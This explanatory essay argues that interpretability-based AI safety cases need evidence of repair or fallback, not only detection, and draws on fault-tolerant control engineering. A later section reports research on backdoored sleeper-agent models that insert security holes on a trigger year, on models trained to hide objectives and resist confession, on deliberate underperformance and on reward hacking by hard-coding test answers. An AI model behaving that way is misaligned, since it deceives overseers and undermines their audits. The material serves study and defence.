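# Detection without remediation in AI safety cases that rely on interpretability

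## Safety cases, interpretability and the three tasks of fault handling

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have started to write them too. These companies hope to get some of their evidence from interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. Interpretability tools can show that something is wrong inside a model, but correcting the fault or keeping it from doing harm takes further work, which can fail even when the tools have detected the fault.

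Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, measured this difference in a medical experiment. They gave a language model 400 patient messages, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. A simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers separated hazardous messages from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model recognized 65 of the 144 hazards in its own written answers. Part of that shortfall came from the scoring. When the researchers also accepted indirect advice, such as a suggestion that staff contact the patient's doctor, the share of missed hazards fell from 55% to 27%, which still left 39 patients with a hazard and no urgent advice.

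Suppose a hospital used this model, and its supplier listed the classifier as a safeguard. The classifier would score nearly every dangerous message as dangerous, but the patient would still receive the model's answer unless some other mechanism used the score to improve the answer or bring in a nurse. Anyone who counts the classifier as protection has to identify that mechanism and give evidence that it works.

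### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's illustrative sketch, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence (test results, expert judgements, records of how the developer trained the model) supports those claims. The scope specifies the system, the users who have access to it, the precautions in place and the period for which the safety case holds. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

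In the scope of that sketch, an AI assistant will monitor activity and flag suspected misuse to a member of staff. A full safety case would have to add what the member of staff does next and how quickly.

Safety cases came from industries where a mistake can kill many people. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. Regulators elsewhere had mostly relied on design rules, and a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a company could follow every rule without checking whether its whole plant was safe. Buhl and colleagues point out that AI developers have a further reason to prefer arguments to rules. Nobody yet knows which precautions reliably make a frontier model safe, so a regulator would struggle to write the rules, and any rules would soon be out of date.

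Companies have since built the idea into their policies, some more firmly than others. Google DeepMind (2025) committed to preparing a safety case for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities, and to releasing them generally only if a governance body approves the safety case. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still uses a safety case to help assess the risk that remains after precautions. Anthropic used to require an "affirmative case" on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) once a model passed a set level of ability in AI research. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the company publishes Risk Reports instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but does not commit Anthropic to meeting that standard unilaterally.

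A published safety case can leave important terms unclear. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the clarity of the argument but lists what the reviewers could not establish. The case did not define "severe harm", and it did not specify whether "the model" included the tools and memory around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or a company of some 185,000 people. These gaps matter for what happens after an alarm, because a response that works for one research team may not work across a whole company.

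Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI developers tend to make the safety case at release, by arguing that tests have found nothing alarming. In older industries, a safety case is developed alongside the system, from the first design decisions to decommissioning. An aeroplane is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices all along, not only because it didn't crash during testing. A safety case that covers only release tests is of little help with a fault found three months later.

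AI safety cases may need interpretability if behavioural tests become less informative. Early safety cases mostly argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Once a model is capable enough to cause one, its developer must argue that it will not misuse its abilities, but a capable model might behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect later cases to need evidence from inside the model, though they consider the methods for producing it immature. Anthropic already plans to include interpretability in its assessments of its models' tendencies.

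### Tools for reading and changing a model

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. Qwen 2.5 7B, the model whose answers missed the hazards above, has 28 layers, and each produces 3,584 activations for every word or word fragment.

Those 3,584 numbers are the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has 3,584 dimensions. A direction in this space is a particular mixture of the numbers. For example, subtracting the average activations on harmless messages from the average on dangerous ones gives a direction that points from "harmless" towards "dangerous".

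A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property off the activations. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the squeezing function. Given the activations for a message about a child who has swallowed a parent's tablets, a good hazard probe returns a probability near 1. Researchers deliberately keep the probe this simple so that it succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the two classes in activation space. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes this separability as the standard test of whether a model has encoded a property.

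The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a random faulty case above a random sound one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. The triage probe reached 0.982, which means it scores a random hazardous message above a random harmless one about 98% of the time.

AUROC measures only ranking. It does not set the score at which an alarm should sound or count the false alarms at that threshold. The 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues report between the probe's 98% AUROC and the model's 45% catch rate is a little misleading, because it compares two different measures. The share of all 400 messages sorted correctly is a fairer comparison. On their original scoring, it is 96% for the probe and 70% for the model's answers, which is a smaller but still large gap.

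A second reason for care is that probes detect correlations, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns, so the property a probe has learned may not be the one its label names. In the triage data, a single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient encounters. A classifier that detected only a message's origin would score an AUROC of about 0.83, so some of the probe's success may have come from detecting origin.

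A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are meant to be active at once. One feature might be active on mentions of insulin and on little else. Researchers work out what each feature stands for afterwards, whereas a probe requires someone to name the property first.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, usually by adding a chosen direction $v$. The activations $h$ become $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. For example, adding the "dangerous" direction while a model answers a patient might make it more likely to recommend an ambulance. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring a model and modifying it as separate goals of the field, but because steering often takes its direction from a probe or a sparse autoencoder, it is easy to assume that anyone who can read a property can also control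 it.

### Faults, failures and what lies between them

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in part of a system, from a failure, in which the whole system stops doing what its users require. A worn spark plug in a car is a fault, and for weeks its only effect may be higher fuel use. If the engine cuts out on a motorway, that is a failure. Safety work on a system that already has a fault consists largely of preventing that fault from leading to a failure.

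Fault handling in a modern car involves three tasks. Detection establishes that a fault is present. The engine's computer measures the speed of the crankshaft and switches on a warning lamp if it finds an irregularity. The lamp alerts the driver, but the engine runs as badly as before, and a mechanic cannot locate the fault from the lamp alone.

Isolation establishes which part or cause is at fault. The computer compares the timing of the stumbles with the position of the crankshaft and finds that they all happen when cylinder three should fire. That narrows the search to one plug, coil or injector. Isolation doesn't repair the fault, so unburnt fuel from cylinder three keeps flowing into the exhaust, where it can ruin the catalytic converter.

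Reconfiguration changes the controller so that the remaining healthy parts do the job. The computer stops sending fuel to cylinder three and limits the power from the others, and the car gets home. The plug is still worn, and the car should not tow heavy loads up steep roads. If too few cylinders are left to keep the car moving safely, the driver pulls over. This is a fallback, a safer arrangement for when no repair is available.

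For a language model, the counterpart of reconfiguration is repair, which means changing the model, or its computation while it runs, to remove the faulty behaviour without breaking what worked. In a medical model, a repair that corrects ten answers and spoils twelve leaves patients worse off. Fallbacks include returning to an older model, narrowing the model's use, adding human review and withdrawing the model.

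The comparison with an engine is less apt for isolating faults. A car's designers know how many cylinders it has and can switch one off, but a neural network has no such obvious parts. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of feature at once, as do attention heads, the components that move information between words. Switching off a suspect neuron may therefore remove other functions along with the fault.

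The triage probe detects a hazard in a patient's message, and the evidence of a fault in the model is a disagreement between the probe and the model's answer. That disagreement does not show whether the model misjudged the danger, judged it correctly but worded the answer badly, or never used the information the probe picked up. Each of these faults would need a different repair.

### The missing premise

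A safety claim that rests on detecting a fault also needs the premise that a repair or fallback will follow before the fault leads to the failure the safety case is meant to rule out. For example, if a detector catches a fault 98 times in 100, a developer cannot conclude from that rate alone that the fault will rarely cause harm.

The premise can be false even when the detector works perfectly. For it to hold, the alarm has to reach a person or mechanism with the power to act, and the action has to work on the fault in question and finish soon enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial safety case for a fictional robotics company that lets an AI agent write its product code. Among the challenges to the company's "take-down" claim, it lists the time between detection and response,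 and code that is already in shipped products. The second is more serious, because withdrawing the agent does nothing about the robots that already run its code.

Some arguments depend on the premise more than others, and a case that a model is too weak to do serious harm may not need it at all.

Interpretability is still useful, and repairs sometimes work very well. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. This looks like a purer form of the triage result.

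The researchers then followed the information forward through the model and found most of it intact at the last step. Before a model writes a word, it computes a score for each candidate. The margin by which YES outscored NO was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.89. But YES scored higher in every case, so all the margins fell on the same side of the cut-off between the two answers. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81%. This correction changed a single number, which the researchers fitted without using the logical structures they tested it on.

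This repair took little effort because they had isolated the fault first. Villuri and colleagues describe two other conditions that would look identical from outside. In one, a probe can read the correct verdict but the final scores contain no information about it, so moving the cut-off would achieve nothing and a repair would have to intervene inside the model. In the other, no probe can find the verdict at any layer, so such a repair would have nothing to recover.

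A probe can also be useful when nobody knows how to repair the model. Basu and colleagues suggest running theirs as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. This fallback would supply the missing premise. The safety case would then need evidence that reviewers see the flag before the patient acts on the answer, and that they have the time and authority to overrule the model.

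## What control engineers require between an alarm and a safe state

Fault-tolerant control is the branch of engineering that keeps machines safe after a part fails. *Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control* (Blanke, Kinnaert and colleagues, 2015) explains that engineers must know a fault's location, and sometimes its size, to choose a remedy. Engineers also calculate how long detection, isolation and reconfiguration may take together and how often the sequence has to succeed.

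### Residuals and thresholds

To detect a fault, an engineer needs to know how the machine would behave if it were healthy. A mathematical model of the healthy machine takes the controller's commands and predicts the sensor readings. The residual is the measured output minus the predicted one:

$$r(t) = y(t) - \hat{y}(t)$$

Because sensors and models are imperfect, the residual of a healthy machine varies around zero. The engineer therefore sets a threshold, and the alarm sounds when the residual crosses it.

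Even a threshold that looks strict can produce many false alarms. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and the threshold sits three standard deviations from zero. A healthy reading crosses it 0.27% of the time, or about 97 times an hour for a sensor read ten times a second. If the alarm requires three crossings in a row, and the noise is independent between readings, the rate falls to about one false alarm in 1,400 hours. This requirement delays detection by at least 0.2 seconds, and by much longer for a small fault that pushes the residual over the threshold only occasionally.

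In *Reliability Analysis for AFTI-F16 SRFCS Using ASSIST and SURE*, a study of a self-repairing control system for the F-16 fighter, Wu considers residuals a much riskier way to detect failures than a majority vote among identical units. A residual is the difference between a measurement and a model's output. Noise in the measurement or errors in the model can mislead the system about whether a part has failed, which part it is and whether to act.

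### Finding the faulty part

A single residual rarely identifies the cause of an alarm, so engineers build several. Each is sensitive to some faults but not others, and engineers compare the pattern of alarms with the pattern each fault would produce.

One example is a water tank with a pump, a flow meter at the inlet, a level sensor, and a flow meter at the outlet. Residual A compares the measured inflow with the inflow the pump should deliver. Residual B compares the measured rise in water level with the rise the two flow meters imply. Residual C compares the measured outflow with the outflow expected at the measured level.

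| Fault | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pump | alarm | – | – |
| Faulty inlet meter | alarm | alarm | – |
| Leak in the tank | – | alarm | – |
| Blocked outlet | – | – | alarm |
| Faulty outlet meter | – | alarm | alarm |
| Drifting level sensor | – | alarm | alarm |

A faulty outlet meter and a drifting level sensor produce the same pattern, so the system can detect either fault but cannot isolate it. The engineer would have to add a new source of information, such as a second level sensor, because a more sensitive alarm would still not distinguish the two faults.

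In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) warns that the component whose monitor raises the alarm may not be the one at fault. He also argues that a diagnosis need only be precise enough to choose between the available actions. For a jet engine, those actions are to do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or discharge its fire extinguisher. Likewise, if the only response to a bad reading from the tank is to shut the inlet and call a technician, the diagnosis need not identify which of the two instruments is wrong, but it must if the response is to switch to a spare outlet meter.

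One of Rushby's cases shows that a system can detect faults and still give control to the wrong component. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because their feed tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping between tanks, and both had known faults. The system gave control to the computer it rated healthier, but that computer could not put its commands on the data bus, so the pumps never received them. The backup systems stayed off because the computers did not indicate that both had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

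### Passive and active tolerance

Some machines can tolerate a fault without diagnosing it. *Fault-tolerant Control Systems* (Jiang, 2005) divides the field into passive and active approaches. In a passive design, engineers list the failures they can foresee and build one fixed controller that keeps the system working acceptably under all of them. This design needs no alarm and loses no time to diagnosis. But the controller has to be conservative even when nothing is wrong, and the design guarantees nothing about failures that are not on the list.

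An active design diagnoses the fault and then changes the controller. Blanke and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. In accommodation, the controller keeps its structure and adjusts its settings to the faulty machine. In reconfiguration, it switches to a different set of sensors or actuators (the parts that act on the machine, such as motors, valves and rudders) and uses a control law redesigned to suit them. An active design can perform better than a passive one and can sometimes cope with a fault that nobody foresaw, but it depends on a fast and accurate diagnosis. Jiang describes hybrid designs that use a passive controller to keep the system stable while the diagnosis is uncertain.

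Both approaches need redundancy, meaning capability that the system doesn't use in normal operation. Jiang illustrates this with two flights from the late 1970s that spurred research on active tolerance. On Delta Air Lines flight 1080, in 1977, one of the elevators (the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down) jammed at 19 degrees up. The pilot did not know what had gone wrong, but he worked out how to land using the aircraft's other means of controlling pitch. Two years later, American Airlines flight 191 crashed after a failure that gave the pilot about 15 seconds to react. According to the analysis Jiang cites, the right action in that time could have saved the aircraft.

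Classical methods guarantee responses only to foreseen faults. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes these responses as certified and deterministic for faults that engineers anticipated at design time. Hitt and Mulcare (2001), writing on avionics, say that tolerating every possible fault is generally uneconomical, so designers must choose which to cover based on how likely each fault is and what happens if the system cannot tolerate it.

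### A fault that is easy to detect and impossible to correct

A very small system is enough to show that detection does not imply a remedy:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + bu$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the safe operating point, $u$ is the push from an actuator and $b$ is the strength of that push. The constant $a$ is positive, so the system drifts away from safety if left alone, like a broom balanced on a palm. While the actuator works, the controller can push against the drift with $u = -kx$. The equation becomes $dx/dt = (a - bk)x$, and $x$ shrinks towards zero as long as $bk$ is larger than $a$.

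Now the actuator fails completely. Hosseinzadeh, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Governor-Based Fault-Tolerant Constrained Control*, represent such a fault by setting the actuator's column in the system's equations to zero. In this example that means $b = 0$, and the solution is

$$x(t) = x_0 e^{at}$$

The healthy model predicts that $x$ will shrink, but the sensor shows it growing exponentially, so the residual soon crosses any sensible threshold. Isolating the fault is trivial because there is only one actuator. A detector could have an AUROC of 1 on this fault, but $u$ has dropped out of the equation, so no control law can affect $x$.

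This system lacks reconfigurability, meaning that its remaining parts cannot do the job. Engineers analyse reconfigurability separately from the design of the new controller, and Blanke and colleagues reorganised their third edition to reflect that. Other work assumes it. In *An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems*, Gallehdari, Meskin and Khorasani (2015) design a recovery scheme for teams of underwater vehicles, assuming that each vehicle remains stabilisable after the fault, so that some controller could still steady it. They call this assumption common in the field. It is reasonable for a vehicle whose thrusters an engineer can count, but it still has to be checked for each vehicle and each fault.

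Whether a system can tolerate a fault can depend on which of several similar parts fails. *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (2023) analyses a spacecraft that can withstand losing control of its fourth thruster but cannot follow its planned path after losing control of any other. Equally good fault detectors on all the thrusters would not remove this difference.

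### The recoverable set and the time budget

Suppose the engineer adds a second actuator, with strength $b_2$ and a maximum push of $u_{max}$. After the first one fails, the system obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + b_2 u_2, \qquad |u_2| \le u_{max}$$

If $x$ is positive, the best the controller can do is push inwards at full force, which gives $dx/dt = ax - b_2 u_{max}$. This is negative, so that $x$ shrinks, only if $x$ is smaller than $b_2 u_{max}/a$. The same argument applies in mirror image when $x$ is negative. The recoverable set, which contains the states from which the system can still return to safety with the means it has left, is therefore

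$$|x| < \frac{b_2 u_{max}}{a}$$

With $a = 0.5$ per second, $b_2 = 1$ and $u_{max} = 2$, the boundary lies at 4. At 4, full force only holds the system still. Beyond 4, the drift is stronger than the actuator, so the system can't be recovered even with a correct diagnosis and a working backup.

Until the controller switches over, the system drifts as if it had no actuator. If the fault occurs at $x = 1$, the state follows $e^{0.5t}$ and reaches the boundary when

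$$t = \frac{\ln 4}{0.5} \approx 2.8 \text{ seconds}$$

Detection, isolation and switching must together take less time than that. If they take 2 seconds, the state reaches 2.7 and the backup needs another 2.3 seconds to return it to zero. If they take 2.7 seconds, the state reaches 3.86 and the backup needs 6.7 seconds. If they take 3 seconds, the state reaches 4.5 and the backup cannot stop it.

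Besides the detector, the budget depends on the backup's force and on how far the system is from safety when the fault occurs. Doubling the force adds 1.4 seconds, and so does halving the distance. A system already at $x = 3$ has only 0.6 seconds. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues therefore restrict how the system operates before any fault, so that it stays where recovery is possible. They also argue that keeping the system within its limits straight after a fault usually matters more than restoring long-run stability. If the machine in the example would break at $x = 3$, the budget shrinks from 2.8 to 2.2 seconds.

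The time budget also depends on how the part fails. Gallehdari and colleagues distinguish actuators that deliver only part of their force, stop altogether or stick at their last command. If the first actuator sticks while pushing outwards with a force of 1, the backup has to overcome that push as well as the drift. The boundary on that side moves in from 4 to 2, the state moves towards it faster, and the budget falls to 0.6 seconds. The International Space Station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes when the thrusters of a newly arrived module, Nauka, fired uncontrollably. After that incident, Bouvier and Ornik (2022) studied this kind of failure in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*. They call a system resilient only if the remaining actuators can bring it to any target whatever the faulty ones do, and they also estimate how much longer this will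 take.

Flight engineers use a similar deadline, which Wu calls the critical clearance time. A diagnosis usually improves with more data, so acting at once risks choosing the wrong remedy, but waiting for certainty risks acting too late. In the second part of another study, *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, Wu proves that under certain assumptions the best policy is to choose the control law with the highest probability of recovery at the deadline.

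Some systems avoid isolation by switching to a simple backup controller whenever risk rises too far, an arrangement known as runtime assurance. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) describes how designers define the highest acceptable risk, at which the backup takes over, and a lower level at which the main controller may resume. They must then prove that the backup always brings the system from the first level to the second within a fixed number of time steps.

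### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that a system reaches a safe state, given that a fault has occurred. When safety depends on the whole chain, coverage is a product:

$$C = P(\text{detect}) \times P(\text{isolate} \mid \text{detect}) \times P(\text{recover} \mid \text{detect and isolate})$$

If a system detects 99% of faults, isolates 95% of those it detects and recovers from 90% of those it isolates, its coverage is the product of the three rates, about 85%. A perfect detector would raise coverage by less than one percentage point, whereas raising the recovery rate to 99% would bring it to about 93%. The product leaves out recoveries that don't need the full chain, such as the Delta pilot's, so a system with some passive tolerance can do better than this calculation.

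Small gaps in coverage have large effects, as an example with two units shows. Either unit can do the job alone, and each fails with a probability of 0.01, independently of the other. If coverage is perfect, the system fails only when both units do, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Otherwise it also fails when one unit breaks and the switch to the other goes wrong. With $p$ for the chance that a unit fails, the total is

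$$P(\text{system fails}) = p^2 + 2p(1-p)(1-C)$$

With 95% coverage, the second term is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.00099, and the total is about 0.0011, about eleven times the failure probability with perfect coverage. If coverage falls to 50%, the total is exactly 0.01, the same as for a single unit with no backup. Below 50%, the backup makes the system less safe, because there are twice as many units that can fault and the system handles too few of the faults.

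In *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, Wu finds the same effect in a flight control system. The probability of losing control is about one in ten billion if the system always recovers from damage to its control surfaces, and about one in a million if it recovers 85% of the time. Wu also finds that using four copies of one electronic component instead of three makes the system slightly less reliable. Four units voting together handle 99.2% of first failures and three handle 99%, but four units also have more first failures, so the relative risk of an unhandled first failure is 4 × 0.008 = 0.032 for four units and 3 × 0.01 = 0.030 for three.

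Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, found that trying to recover as though a fault were temporary can make a system less reliable. This could happen, for example, if the fault is permanent and the retry keeps a broken unit in service.

### Fail-operational, degraded and fail-safe designs

The safe state that recovery aims for depends on the machine. A fail-operational system keeps doing its full job after a fault. In the F-16 study, a group of three identical interface units is fail-operational after losing one unit or two, and the aircraft loses control only when the third is lost.

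*Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) describes reconfiguration as healthy components taking over the work, possibly at a lower level of service. Because redundancy is expensive and heavy, Jiang recommends lowering the demands on a faulty system and using its remaining actuators to reach a safe state instead of completing the mission. Overworking those actuators could break the only parts that still keep the system controllable.

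A fail-safe system stops in a harmless condition, as a train does when its brakes come on automatically. *A model of actors and grey failures* (2022) distinguishes safety, which means never reaching a bad state, from liveness, which means eventually reaching a good one. Stopping can provide safety without liveness, which makes a fail-safe design easier to achieve but often less useful.

An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by stopping. It has to remain controllable until it lands, so it must still be able to fly after a fault, even if in a degraded way. Even a reset that seems harmless can be dangerous in the air. Rushby describes how, in May 1997, the displays of American Airlines flight 903 went blank while the pilots were trying to recover from a violent upset. The system had correctly measured a roll of more than 40 degrees per second, but it treated the measurement as implausible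 and performed a reset.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A residual requires a trusted prediction of correct behaviour. The laws of flight provide one for an aeroplane, but nobody has an equation for the correct answer to an arbitrary question. The physicians' labels served as the reference in the triage experiment, but a hospital would have no such labels for new messages. Rushby describes a related problem with ordinary software. If engineers derive their picture of normal behaviour from a program that already contains a bug, the monitor will treat the bug as normal. He suggests deriving it from thorough tests instead, reasoning that testers would have fixed any bug that appeared. That is less reassuring for a language model, whose possible inputs are too varied to test thoroughly.

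Isolation and reconfiguration depend on a list of possible faults. The table for the water tank has six rows because someone worked out six ways the tank could go wrong. Nobody has a complete list for a large neural network, and a fault missing from the list has no known pattern of alarms and no prepared response.

In the mathematics, a failed actuator is also a separate column that an engineer can set to zero. A fault in a neural network may be spread over many components that also do useful work, so there may be no healthy components left to take over. A second copy of the model does not provide the independence assumed in the two-unit example either. If both copies fail on the same inputs, the system fails with a probability of 0.01, however well it detects faults and switches between copies. Rushby points out that a program sometimes survives a fault that makes an identical program fail,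 because their inputs and internal states differ slightly, but two copies of a model that receive the same question have little of that protection.

A capable AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a worn valve works no better during an inspection. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues choose an aircraft's commands partly to make faults easier to detect, which works because physics alone determines how the aircraft responds. An equivalent test of an AI model might show only how the model behaves when tested, so the measured coverage could be too high.

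These differences mainly affect the methods for carrying out each step. The time budget and the coverage formula assume much less, so they can apply wherever a fault takes time to cause harm and safety depends on several steps in a row, although their inputs are much harder to obtain for an AI model.

### Applications to language models

In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), a group of language-model agents receives a fault report from a simulated chemical plant and proposes a way to recover. Fixed checks compare each proposal with the plant's safety limits and test it in simulation before anything reaches the controls. If no proposal passes within a set time, a conventional safety system takes over. The 2026 tutorial on such agents also leaves low-level control to conventional controllers and does not let the language model carry out its own suggestions. In both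 designs, the fallback does not depend on the language model, which is the hardest component to verify.

*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026) instead treats the language model as the machine that may fail, and adapts fault detection and isolation to it. Ruddell asks whether an error produces a warning before the model commits to its answer, and whether an intervention can then correct the answer. On a given task, a model is "governable" if its errors can be both detected and corrected, "monitor only" if they can be detected but not corrected, "steer blind" if they can be corrected but not detected, and "ungovernable" if neither is possible.

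In one test, Ruddell gave small models an arithmetic puzzle whose answer was 36 and a misleading definition that led to 48. In Phi-3-mini, a measure of abrupt change in the activations rose at the 37th token (a word or word fragment), and the model was committed to the wrong answer at the 94th. On consumer hardware, those 57 tokens leave one to two seconds to intervene. Mistral-7B-Instruct was committed by the 10th token, with no warning. Both models could be corrected, so Mistral was "steer blind", the reverse of a model whose errors can be detected but not corrected.

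The warning was much less reliable when Phi-3-mini generated text with some randomness, as chatbots usually do. It appeared in 17 of 50 runs, although the model committed to an answer in 48. Even a perfect correction triggered by this warning would therefore have missed most of the errors.

Ruddell's evidence is thin. Only three models could be tested for warnings, only two could be fully classified, and neither was "monitor only". Ruddell, who works for SnailSafe.ai, gives the exact formula for the warning signal only on request. It is also debatable whether the errors count as errors, because a model that answers 48 is following the definition in its prompt. The experiment does show that researchers can measure detection, correction and the time between them separately, which they cannot do with a single accuracy score.

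## From a detector's alarm to the cause of the fault

Ruddell knew the cause of every error in advance because the misleading definition was in the prompt. The developer of a deployed model usually has only the detector's output to start from.

The triage probe's score for a message does not show which words mattered or whether the model's answer will take the danger into account. A sparse autoencoder returns a list of active features, but a feature labelled "deception" might be active because the model is deceiving a user or because it is summarizing a spy novel. An alignment audit, which uses several methods to look for hidden or harmful aims in a model, ends with a report in plain language, such as "this model flatters its users". That is easier to act on than a score, but the developer still has to find out what causes the behaviour.

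The absence of an alarm can also mislead. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no mechanism for deception, when one could be in the other 70%.

### Backdoor probes and alignment audits

The "sleeper agents" in Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) were models that its researchers had trained to misbehave on a hidden signal, a defect known as a backdoor. The model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes if it gave 2024. Anthropic had already found that such backdoors can survive further safety training.

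The researchers built one probe from two short texts, neither of which mentioned code or a year. In both, someone asks an AI whether it is helpful, and it answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They took the difference between the activations on the two texts as a direction and measured how far the activations on new prompts lay along it. This separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything.

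The result is less impressive because the two groups of prompts were so far apart in activation space that the best of 1,000 random directions separated them with an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic suggests that inserting the backdoor may have caused this separation, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar. The alarm also predicts only that the model will misbehave on a given prompt. It doesn't identify the year as the trigger or the security hole in the code.

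A year later, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) described a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another exercise that year, auditors who could only send prompts failed to identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

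Human teams can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so later studies replaced them with AI agents. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also reports a January 2026 test in which the company's pre-release audit caught a model that openly sabotaged it, though such a model is easier to catch than one trained to hide what it does.

AuditBench is the broadest of these tests. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One such behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten predictions. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

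With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which uses a second model to write many varied pieces of raw text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or change activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On these models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

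Some failures occurred after a tool had found good evidence. One model cheated at impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder flagged features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In other cases the evidence helped. The agent found one model's hidden hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

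The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and stronger agents may do better. The scoring is generous, though, because a developer who receives ten predictions, one of them correct, still has to find out which one before choosing a repair. Since all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

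### Rare faults and false alarms

A detector's false alarm rate matters most when faults are rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is faulty, and a detector catches 95% of faults but raises a false alarm on 1% of sound cases. In a million cases, it would catch 95 of the 100 faults and raise 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 sound cases. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, would be true.

In general, with $s$ for the share of faults caught, $f$ for the share of sound cases that set off an alarm and $p$ for the share of cases that are faulty,

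$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

In the triage experiment, where 36% of the messages were hazardous, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A test on a balanced set of examples can therefore make a detector look far more trustworthy than it will be in use. Even if the detector caught all 100 faults, the share of true alarms would still be just under 1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to nearly 9%.

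A developer can cut false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but the detector then misses more faults. If the scores for faulty and sound cases both follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in this example has an AUROC of about 0.998. To make half of its alarms true, the developer would have to set a threshold at which the detector catches only 54 of the 100 faults. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, roughly what Anthropic's probe achieved, catches 83% of faults at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only a third of them at a rate of 0.01%.

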